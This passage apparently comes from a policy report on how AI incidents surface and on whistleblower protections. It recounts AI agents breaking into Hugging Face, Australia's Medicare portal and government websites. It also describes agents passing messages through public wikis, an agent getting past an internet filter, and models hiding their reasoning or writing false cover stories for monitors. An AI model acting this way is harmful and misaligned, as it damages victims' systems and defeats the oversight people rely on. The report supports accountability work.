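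Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach of Australia's Medicare portal on 23 September, 97 days after an OpenAI agent got in. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes him as saying that OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government. He also set up a taskforce to review the incident.

Apparently nobody knew for about the first eight weeks, and OpenAI then knew for nearly four weeks before Australia did. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a full account, but it now says it should have shared its early findings sooner. Australian officials took another 11 days to contact the company after reading OpenAI's email. That part of the delay is hard to blame on OpenAI, although a phone call to the right person would probably have got faster attention.

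OpenAI sent its email six days after the wiki story. The publicity may have led the company to send it sooner, though nobody has shown a connection. OpenAI still deserves some credit for reporting an intrusion that neither the victim nor any journalist seems to have noticed.

### American government websites and the training pause

On 25 September OpenAI announced that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites. They had taken public information from the Census Bureau and from two sites run by the SEC. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had logged into SEC accounts or accessed anything private there.

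Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, had been looking into similar activity from outside. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, which relays an Associated Press report, says Transluce found a crude, unsuccessful attack on an Education Department website, presumably by OpenAI's agents. The lab also found misuse of the websites of two other federal departments and five states, but could not firmly link all of it to OpenAI.

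At about the same time, OpenAI reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The company noticed the problem, acted on it and told the public within five days, but it had just been through two months of damaging publicity and may not behave this way in a quieter year.

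Three days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. No outsider had been harmed, so there was no victim to report the problem, and the public learned of it from the newspaper.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

The other leading companies had similar problems. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The tests went back to April, so the public may have learned of some of the break-ins more than three months late. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed a breach after the Hugging Face attack. Google confirmed its own case only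 after a press report.

The sequence suggests that one disclosure makes others more likely. A company that reads about a rival's agents has a reason to search its own logs, and it can admit a fault more easily when a competitor has just admitted a worse one. Nobody has shown that this is why Anthropic and Meta came forward when they did.

### The incidents side by side

A dash marks a point on which there is no firm information.

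| Incident | Who noticed first | Who told the public first | Time until the public knew | Part played by regulators, evaluators or employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face, though OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs | Hugging Face | 5 days, and 10 days until OpenAI named its own agents | METR and Redwood investigated afterwards |
| Anthropic's three breaches | – | Anthropic | Up to about 4 months | – |
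| Meta's breach | – | Meta | – | – |
| Google's case | – | The press | – | – |
| German wiki | A moderator, who took it for spam | Independent researchers and Reuters | 103 days | Unnamed insiders spoke to Reuters, and the European Commission received a report |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | The Australian prime minister | 97 days | The government acted as the victim, not as an AI regulator |
| American government websites | – | OpenAI and Transluce | – | Transluce searched from outside |
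| Agent that got past an internet filter | OpenAI | OpenAI | 5 days | – |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | The Wall Street Journal | – | Unnamed insiders may have spoken to the newspaper |

Victims were the first to tell the public about two of the nine incidents, AI companies about three, and the press about two. Independent researchers and Reuters together were first to report another, and OpenAI and Transluce were first to report the last. No employee went public by name about any of the nine, and no evaluator working inside a company was the first to reveal one.

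The six kinds of problem came to light in different ways:

| Kind of problem | What came to light | How |
|---|---|---|
| (a) What a model can do or tends to do | Agents can break into well-defended systems and work together without instructions to do so | A victim, then the company |
| (b) Internal use of an unreleased model | An unreleased model, built to be highly persistent, carried out most of the Hugging Face attack | The company |
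| (c) Weak security | Flaws in OpenAI's test systems and in the systems of the organisations its agents entered | Victims and the company |
| (d) Company conduct | OpenAI let a test continue after an alert, stayed silent about the wiki and was slow to tell Australia | The company's own report, unnamed insiders and a government |
| (e) Patterns across companies | Agents at four companies got out of control | Separate announcements and a press report |
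| (f) Hazards that nobody has noticed | Agents can use forgotten public websites to pass messages | Independent researchers, unless OpenAI knew first |

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack gives the date on which staff decided not to stop a dangerous test, a detail about conduct that companies seldom publish. By the time the report came out, two members of Congress had sent the company questions and outside investigators had been on site. The report might have been less candid without that scrutiny.

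### What victims can and cannot see

The victim of an AI incident has evidence that the AI company does not control. Hugging Face had its own record of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, could publish without anyone's permission, and had users to warn. None of OpenAI's outside evaluators was as free to publish.

But Hugging Face is a technology company whose security team could respond around the clock. The wiki's moderator saw the agents' posts and misunderstood them, and Services Australia seems to have noticed nothing. Even Hugging Face did not catch everything in time to warn anyone. In May, OpenAI's agents had used leaked access keys to create a repository and run a small program on Hugging Face's platform. The public learned of this only in late August, from OpenAI's report. OpenAI has found no connection between the May episode and the July attack.

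Some victims may also prefer to stay anonymous. The agents used another company's service to store stolen keys and attack code, and OpenAI's report refers to that company only as "Organization 1". Reuters was the first to publicly name a third company, the cloud computing provider Modal, and Fortune (2026) later confirmed the name. The agents had broken into a program that one of Modal's customers was running, and Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

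Victims can report a problem only after it has harmed someone outside the company. If agents had attacked only OpenAI's internal systems in July, or if a manager had cut short the tests of a model that later turned out to be harmless, there would have been no victim to report it. A safety system that depends on victims also can't detect a catastrophe until it has happened.

### What companies find when they look

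OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion two months after it happened by searching its records of everything its agents had done. No outsider could search those records. In September, OpenAI said publicly that a large review of its agents' internet use was still under way, so it may find more incidents.

OpenAI began looking for incidents in earnest only after the Hugging Face attack. Before that, staff had dealt with each alert separately and moved on. Hugging Face's disclosure prompted the review that uncovered a different incident on the other side of the world. Victims and company reviews are complements in the sense used earlier, because Hugging Face's report made OpenAI's own records far more useful.

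The drawback is that the company decides whether and when to disclose an incident. After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says OpenAI refused to answer. If Reuters' sources are right, some people at OpenAI knew about the wiki around that time or learned of it soon afterwards. Ryan promised hearings if Democrats won the House in the November elections.

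A legal deadline would reduce some of this delay. If OpenAI had been required to tell Australia within 15 days of discovering the Medicare intrusion, the government would have known by 30 August, 11 days earlier than it did, assuming OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 15 August. With a 72-hour deadline, the government would have known more than three weeks earlier. But no deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened the eight weeks in which OpenAI did not know about the intrusion. Only better monitoring, or someone else reading the records, could have done that.

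Existing reporting duties might not have applied either. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like these. Those laws also direct reports to a government office, so the owner of a small wiki affected by an incident might still not be told. OpenAI says it now notifies organisations when it finds that its agents may have affected their systems.

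### Journalists and independent researchers

The people who discovered the wiki had no access to OpenAI, no contract with it and no friendly relationship to protect. No company could redact their findings, and they published their raw data. They resemble short sellers who expose corporate fraud, except that they had no obvious way to profit.

The researchers' method worked because the agents had left messages in public. It could show what the agents did and when, but very little about what OpenAI's managers knew, so Reuters also needed people with inside knowledge. The two kinds of evidence made each other more credible. Without the researchers' evidence, OpenAI could have dismissed Reuters' sources as disgruntled or mistaken, and its silence might have looked like ignorance if those sources had not spoken to Reuters.

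Press coverage also prompted companies to confirm incidents. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident after a news story, though it had reportedly refused to answer members of Congress. Google confirmed its case after a press report. But journalists cannot compel a company to hand over documents, and OpenAI could confirm the incident without saying when it found out.

Neither group fits the choice between government inspectors and company insiders, since both are outsiders without legal powers.

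### How fair a test this is

Hardly any regulator had the power to look for such problems in 2026, so it would be wrong to conclude from that year that regulators are useless at finding them. Even the European Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August, after most of these events. Evaluators had a slightly better chance, but METR's study of four companies covered February and March, before the message board appeared in May. METR's team at Anthropic started only in October.

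Employees had the best chance to alert outsiders before the attack on Hugging Face. Some at OpenAI saw the warning signs in May and June, and some people with inside knowledge later talked to Reuters, but none of them is known to have told an outsider before the attack.

### What is missing from the list

This list includes only incidents that somebody disclosed. Most involved agents that reached the internet and left traces on other people's systems, and half the accounts on the German wiki had names that made their origin nearly obvious. The agents would have been much harder to find if they had used random names or a company's private servers. The list contains no case in which a model secretly scored too high on a weapons test or a company quietly dropped a promised safeguard. These things may not have happened, or they may have happened without leaving evidence that outsiders could see.

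Researchers could estimate how many affected websites remain undiscovered. Suppose Group A finds 20 sites and Group B, searching independently, finds 15, of which 5 are also on Group A's list. Group A has then found a third of Group B's sites. If it has also found a third of all affected sites, the total is about 60. The two groups have found 30 between them, so about 30 remain undiscovered. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The true total would probably be higher than 60, because both groups would tend to find the sites that are easiest to find. The method also can't account for incidents that never reached a public website.

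The nine cases are not independent, because OpenAI's review and the researchers' search both followed the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face had missed the break-in, several of the other cases might still be unknown. OpenAI also appears most often in the list, perhaps because its agents misbehaved more, or because more people were looking for their misbehavior.

The table probably understates employees' role. In the passages that Willison quotes, Reuters describes its sources on the wiki only as "people familiar with the matter". Nolan calls them OpenAI employees, but Reuters's phrase could also cover former staff, lawyers or security consultants. Dyck and colleagues had the same difficulty with corporate fraud, where a newspaper could get the credit for a secret tip. Someone who knew about OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra may have told the Wall Street Journal, in which case the table credits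 a newspaper with an insider's disclosure.

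## What AI employees have disclosed, and what keeps others silent

Since 2024, employees of AI companies have publicly made claims about contracts and forecast human extinction, often in the same interview. Anyone with a copy of a contract can check the claims about it, but there is no comparable way to check the forecasts.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest disclosure so far was about OpenAI's exit agreements. From at least 2019 until May 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. For many of them, these shares were most of their pay. The agreement also forbade signers from mentioning that it existed, so the people who knew most about it could not warn their colleagues.

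Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement and described its terms to the news site Vox. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the value of the shares he risked at nearly $2 million. After Vox published the story, Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would. The company then released most former staff from the agreements. Altman also said he had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox later obtained company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back, though the signature does not prove that he had read the clause.

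Journalists could read the contracts, so outsiders did not have to trust Kokotajlo. An evaluator testing OpenAI's models would never have come across the contracts. A regulator could have demanded them, but only if it had a reason to ask what departing employees signed.

In July 2024, OpenAI insiders complained to the SEC that other restrictions in the company's agreements could keep staff from talking to regulators. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the terms appeared to require staff to seek permission before raising concerns with a regulator. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar such disclosures. It published its whistleblowing policy that October.

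### Warnings about security

Employees worried about security at AI companies long before the incidents of 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that internal warnings at OpenAI began before ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

Some employees have shared safety concerns with outsiders in confidence. For a report commissioned by the US State Department, the company Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* reports that one employee feared their lab could not contain a highly capable system that tried to escape, and that many technical staff privately thought a skilled attacker could steal their company's secrets. Gladstone's report came out in March 2024, and two years later AI agents got out of test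 environments at four companies. But Gladstone did not name the employees who raised these concerns or say where they worked, so readers could not tell which company to question.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team studying how to control very powerful models, in April 2024. In a podcast interview that June, he said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's defences against foreign spies were too weak, and had sent it to board members after a serious security incident. He said OpenAI reprimanded him for this and later dismissed him for sharing a different document with outside researchers. OpenAI replied that his concerns had not led to his dismissal and disputed his description of its security. In July, the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023 and that the company had not told the public. The report supported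 Aschenbrenner's general point about security but did not establish why he was dismissed.

In September 2026, the New York Times published a more specific account, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). It reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures as a result.

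The reporters saw the messages, so this is much better evidence than someone's memory of a conversation, but the public cannot read them. OpenAI's spokesman said the company took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, though he accepted that it needed to move faster on security.

These emails complicate OpenAI's account of the attack, in which the leaders handling incidents in early July did not understand that agents were communicating. That may well be true, since the emails seem to have been about monitoring in general, not the agents' message board. But executives had already heard that monitoring was inadequate, so a failure to notice does not fully explain the attack. Nobody knows whether better monitoring would have prevented it.

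Outsiders who reported security flaws fared little better. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI about a way into its systems that could have exposed employees' internal messages. Frenkel and colleagues report that OpenAI's security chief called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. When a nonprofit reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats, its report made no progress until one of the researchers contacted friends at the company. In these cases people found and reported the problem, but those who received the reports were slow to act.

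### Resignations over safety

Several insiders have publicly explained why they resigned, in very different amounts of detail. Jan Leike's complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024, that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of AI safety, was a judgement about priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Fortune later reported that his team had never received the 20 per cent of computing power OpenAI had promised it, a more exact claim that an auditor could check against the company's computing records.

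In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. An investigator with only the letter could only ask him for more detail. In the same week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. That decision was already public, but she added a prediction that financial pressure would weaken OpenAI's promises to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, according to Tech Brew's summary of her argument (2026).

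Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a post that drew more than 115 million views. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received his first shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could lose money by criticising that company.

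Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected it would have to cut corners if it kept racing. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. He was warning about incentives and did not accuse anyone of breaking a particular rule.

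Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, gave a more informative reply. He leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making models pursue the aims their developers intend. He wrote that Coxon was right, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to solve the problem. The percentage is only his opinion, but as head of this research he should know whether a plan exists, and he had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing answer.

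David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI carried weight because, in three and a half years there, he had led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an Atlantic essay, which The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* dates to 3 October 2026, he argued that OpenAI was rushing from launch to launch without enough care. According to extracts on the blog thezvi, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI could disprove this by naming such a colleague.

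Robinson mainly blamed a culture of optimism in which people expect to solve problems as they arise. Inspectors can't measure optimism directly, but records might show how often OpenAI delayed a launch because a test was unfinished. Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism correct and said Robinson had no preformed opinions about human extinction. OpenAI said in a response quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* that it was working more with external evaluators, improving its monitoring, and pausing training or holding back models when necessary.

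### Palisade's interviews and the Axios report

In September 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI, published video interviews with current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that 12 of the 22 recorded interviews were public. Palisade found participants through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety staff are over-represented. The only participant from Anthropic was Jeffrey Ladish, a former employee who went on to lead Palisade.

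Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. The interviews are good evidence that some well-informed people hold these views and will state them under their own names, but not of how many colleagues agree. SMARTmania compares them with a larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the median estimate among 1,489 people was 10 per cent for extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Only about a tenth of the people it contacted responded, and those most worried about AI may have been more likely to answer.

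On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which had far more sources, all unnamed. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies described unreleased models much more powerful than those on sale. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

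Two of the claims were about model behavior that tests could confirm or refute. The sources said that some models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Axios published no test records and did not say how often this happened or under what conditions. "Impossible to control" could mean anything from ignoring an instruction to escaping from a test environment. METR's team at Anthropic may be able to check the claim there, since METR has read models' raw reasoning in earlier work.

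OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides. It said it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. In the replies as Mills reports them, neither company denied the claims about the models.

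The report also changed what politicians asked for. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes Representative Greg Casar as saying that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. Unlike Axios, a congressional committee could question them under oath and demand the test results.

### Facts and judgements

| Disclosure | Main factual claim | Main judgement | What outsiders could check |
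|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements, 2024 | OpenAI could take back earned shares from people who refused to sign | This silenced critics | The contracts |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | He warned the board about security before he lost his job | OpenAI's security was too weak | A break-in that the press later reported, but not the reason for his dismissal |
| Emails to OpenAI executives, reported in September 2026 | Executives put the release date ahead of a request for better monitoring | OpenAI neglected security | The messages, which reporters saw but the public did not |
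| Coxon, September 2026 | Staff at both companies believe AI could kill everyone | Both companies are acting irresponsibly | Public statements by colleagues such as Hubinger |
| Robinson, October 2026 | He knew of no colleague with experience in aviation or nuclear safety | OpenAI's culture is too optimistic | The backgrounds of OpenAI's staff |
| Palisade's interviews, September 2026 | Some named researchers expect a serious chance of extinction | The companies should slow down | That these people hold these views |
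| Axios report, November 2026 | Unreleased models hide their reasoning and resist control | The models may be too dangerous to release | Very little without the test records |

A judgement can still be useful. If an experienced safety researcher thinks a model is dangerous, a regulator should want to know why, and the answer may lead the regulator to a record it can demand. But the same opinion from 20 colleagues is not 20 independent pieces of evidence, because they may all have read the same memo or discussed the same test.

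Documents avoid some of these difficulties. Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately before it leaked. Under the draft, an order to stop training a dangerous model would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. Readers may disagree about whether this is too weak or a sensible limit on official power, but they can judge it without having to trust the person who leaked it.

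### What employees see and what they miss

The emails at OpenAI show what only insiders are likely to see. An inspector who tested the models afterwards might have found that monitoring was poor, but not that someone had asked for more of it and executives had answered with a deadline. That exchange matters because it suggests the company knowingly took a risk. Employees can also notice when practice differs from a published promise, as with the computing power promised to Leike's team, and they know what their colleagues say when no journalist or regulator is present.

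Employees see much less of other teams. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024, said the company had been splitting into more isolated groups and its direction was becoming harder to influence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Constant reorganisations made this worse. An engineer in such a company might see a dangerous result and never learn that another team had fixed it, or assume another team was handling a danger when nobody was.

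Employees also know little about rival companies. Coxon said people justified moving faster with what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China. If staff at each company believe that the others are more reckless, they may all accept risks they would otherwise refuse. An evaluator with access to several companies, or a regulator that receives reports from all of them, could tell staff whether that belief is true.

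Nobody understands some of the dangers, and more freedom to speak would not change that. Robinson said that alignment is a problem of science, not engineering, because researchers do not know how to solve it. Staff can report that a model's written reasoning looks suspicious, but without better science they may be unable to tell what the model would do if nobody were watching.

### Why others stay silent

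Money is the most obvious deterrent. OpenAI no longer threatens to take back shares that people have earned, but most staff expect further shares that they would lose if dismissed, and OpenAI can usually dismiss an employee without giving a reason. Suppose an engineer expects $2 million in future shares and thinks there is a one in ten chance that she will lose her job if she reports a problem. Her expected loss is $200,000 before counting her salary, while most of the benefit of her report goes to other people. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so its staff can also see how bad news affects the value of the shares they already own.

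It can be hard to prove that a dismissal was retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague and that her objections played no part. She denies discriminating against him. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, argue that such uncertainty is itself a warning to everyone still at the company. They may be right whichever account is true, because her former colleagues can't see the evidence.

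Contracts can silence people long after they leave a company. When Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical book about the company, its owner Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting the book. Transformer reports that at a public event in London, she pretended to seal her lips and gestured to another speaker to answer whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

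Losing a job is even riskier for employees whose right to live in the country depends on it. An engineer in the United States on an H-1B visa, a common permit for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave, and her family may have to move too. A promise of compensation after a long court case would not help her much during those 60 days.

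Many employees also stay quiet because they think they can do more good that way. Staff who confided in Gladstone feared they would lose their influence over important decisions if they spoke publicly. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. This is a reasonable argument for someone with real influence, but it could keep them quiet indefinitely, since the next decision can always seem too important to miss. Loyalty can make the argument more persuasive, because people who like their colleagues and believe in the company's mission may not want to help its critics.

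Doubt is harder to overcome. An employee may have seen one worrying graph without knowing how the test worked, and being publicly wrong would damage her reputation and perhaps the credibility of the next person who speaks. Others expect speaking up to change nothing. The employees who told the Times about OpenAI's monitoring said managers had dismissed their questions or acted too slowly each time, which would discourage anyone who saw it.

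Finally, an employee may fear causing the harm she wants to prevent. If she tells a journalist that a company does not monitor a particular server, an attacker may read the article before an engineer fixes the gap. Deciding what is evidence and what is secret is also risky for the employee herself, as the dismissal of Tomek Korbak and his two colleagues at OpenAI suggests.

### Reporting channels and how staff regard them

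A good internal channel could remove some of these obstacles, because employees can give the company full details without exposing secrets. OpenAI was the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, and Transformer reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to become the second. Transformer criticised OpenAI's policy for offering few specific guarantees. Reports also go through OpenAI's legal team. Because those lawyers would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a lawsuit, they have a reason to limit its liability, even if they also want to fix the problem.

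The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, urges AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Its founder, Karl Koch, also wants them to publish how many reports they receive and what happens next. OpenAI had not agreed to this when Transformer wrote about it. The number of reports is hard to interpret on its own, but readers could at least tell from figures on outcomes whether reports ever led to changes. AIWI rates companies only on how open they are about their policies, so a company could score well even if its reporting channel works badly.

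Koch told Transformer that one AI company, which he would not name, had responded to the campaign with a formal legal demand to stop.

There are few reliable figures on what AI employees think of these channels. Current and former insiders have told AIWI that many staff do not know about, understand or trust their company's system. One felt uncomfortable even asking how it worked. Another expected to face subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for making an official report. Some employees have these worries, but interviews like these cannot measure how common they are.

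A survey could measure that, and AIWI has designed an anonymous one for any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. To keep out impostors, AIWI asks trivial questions that only someone inside a company could answer and monitors how people move through the form. The precaution is sensible, but the monitoring might put off the most anxious employees, whose answers matter most. The results would need to include the number of respondents from each company, because a figure of 60 per cent means little if it comes from 15 people, 12 of whom work on the same safety team.

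AI companies could also survey their own staff, as Boeing did, but a regulator might have to make them publish the results, since Boeing's became public only through a whistleblower.

### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. One is to stop rivals from copying models that are very expensive to develop. Some information is also dangerous in itself, such as a detailed account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack. Finally, customers expect a company to protect their data, and an employee who leaks conversations to prove a point about safety could expose the private lives of thousands of people.

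Managers also need to hear bad news while it is still uncertain. If any engineer could publish a colleague's half-finished analysis, people would put less in writing, and inspectors would have fewer records to read. Transformer describes executives' fear that overly broad whistleblower protections could make a company unmanageable or let staff release trade secrets at will. A company may also know something its critic does not, such as the result of a second test, but be unable to reply without revealing more.

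These arguments support rules about what employees may reveal and to whom. They can justify forbidding an engineer to post a model's code online, or asking her to report a security flaw to the people who can fix it before she talks to a newspaper. They do not justify a lifelong ban on criticism, because a former employee can say that her company ignores warnings without revealing how its models work. They also do not explain why OpenAI had to keep the ban secret.

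Confidentiality is a weaker reason to withhold information from a regulator than from the public, although regulators can also leak information or have it stolen. An employee who reports to a regulator still has to trust that someone there will read and understand the report.

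## What the law protects employees for reporting

An employee who goes to a regulator also relies on the law to protect her from retaliation by her employer. As the 2024 signatories complained, that protection usually covers only reports of illegal activity.

Sayidali and colleagues explain that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. One federal statute protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" even when nobody has broken a rule, but it covers only government employees. Laws for private-sector workers generally protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of legal violations. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* quotes a letter in which 22 groups wrote that technology insiders' disclosures were often "about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal".

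Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company discovers that an unreleased model has been changing the code of the company's training systems. The company promised that a person would approve every change, but nobody has approved any for the past month. There has been no accident, and she doesn't know whether any law applies. If the company had no legal duty to keep its promise, she may have no protection for reporting this. If a new law makes the promise binding, she can report the same facts as a violation.

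### California's SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the full text of SB 53. Besides the duties on companies described earlier, it forbids a frontier developer to punish certain employees, or silence them by contract, for disclosing either of two things:

- a violation of SB 53's safety rules
- a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk.

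The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this, but she doesn't have to be right.

The engineer's best argument is that the company has broken SB 53's safety rules. A large developer's published framework must cover risks from its internal use of models, and a company that doesn't follow its framework violates the law. She can report a violation if the framework promised human approval. Her case is harder if the promise appeared only in a blog post, though the law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. That ban excludes statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that meant to keep its promise might not have violated the ban.

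Without a violation, an employee would have to show a danger that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological or nuclear one, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. An engineer who has seen a month of unapproved code changes may struggle to explain how they could lead to such an incident.

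These provisions also cover her only if she is "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". She qualifies if she works on the team that monitors the model, but probably not if she maintains servers and came across the approval records by chance. Luskin (2025) points out in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the definition also leaves out contractors, consultants and external auditors. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

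SB 53 preserves the right of other employees to report violations under California's general whistleblower statute, so "illusion" is too strong. The server engineer could still report that the company had broken its framework. But SB 53 does not protect her for reporting a danger that breaks no rule, which is the kind of report the 2024 signatories most wanted to make safe.

The law protects employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't list journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own summaries of risks from internal models. Officials would have to compare the engineer's report with the company's summary to notice that they conflict. The Attorney General may pass the engineer's report to other state agencies but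 doesn't have to.

The "Attorney General" in SB 53 is almost certainly California's, because the law also requires the Attorney General to report every year to the state's governor and legislature on what employees have disclosed. Luskin finds it unclear whether the term means the state or the federal official. She also questions whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority", and that doubt is harder to dismiss.

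Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. An employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or a violation to use this channel. The company must update her every month on its investigation. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses. A quarter could be too long for the engineer's problem, since the model might make thousands more changes before a director hears about it.

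If a company dismisses an employee who made a report, she has to show that the report contributed to the decision. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can temporarily block the dismissal while the case continues, and has to consider whether refusing to do so would deter her colleagues from reporting. Luskin notes that SB 53 doesn't specify what back pay or compensation she could win.

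This protection could shrink if Congress overrides state AI laws. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that a federal draft in June included a three-year override of state laws on the development of AI models. If Congress cancelled California's safety duties without replacing them, the engineer would lose her best argument even if the state's whistleblower provisions stayed in place.

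### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal bill, S. 1792, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would avoid some of these limits. U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with five other senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their jobs, when they report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress, or someone at work with the authority to deal with the problem.

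The bill covers two kinds of report:

- An **AI security vulnerability** is any security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or other means.
- An **AI violation** is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The company's violation of its framework would not count as a breach of federal law, because the framework is binding only under California law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want it to also cover violations of state AI laws. Until the bill does so, or Congress passes its own safety rules, the engineer would have to base any claim to protection on the danger being reported.

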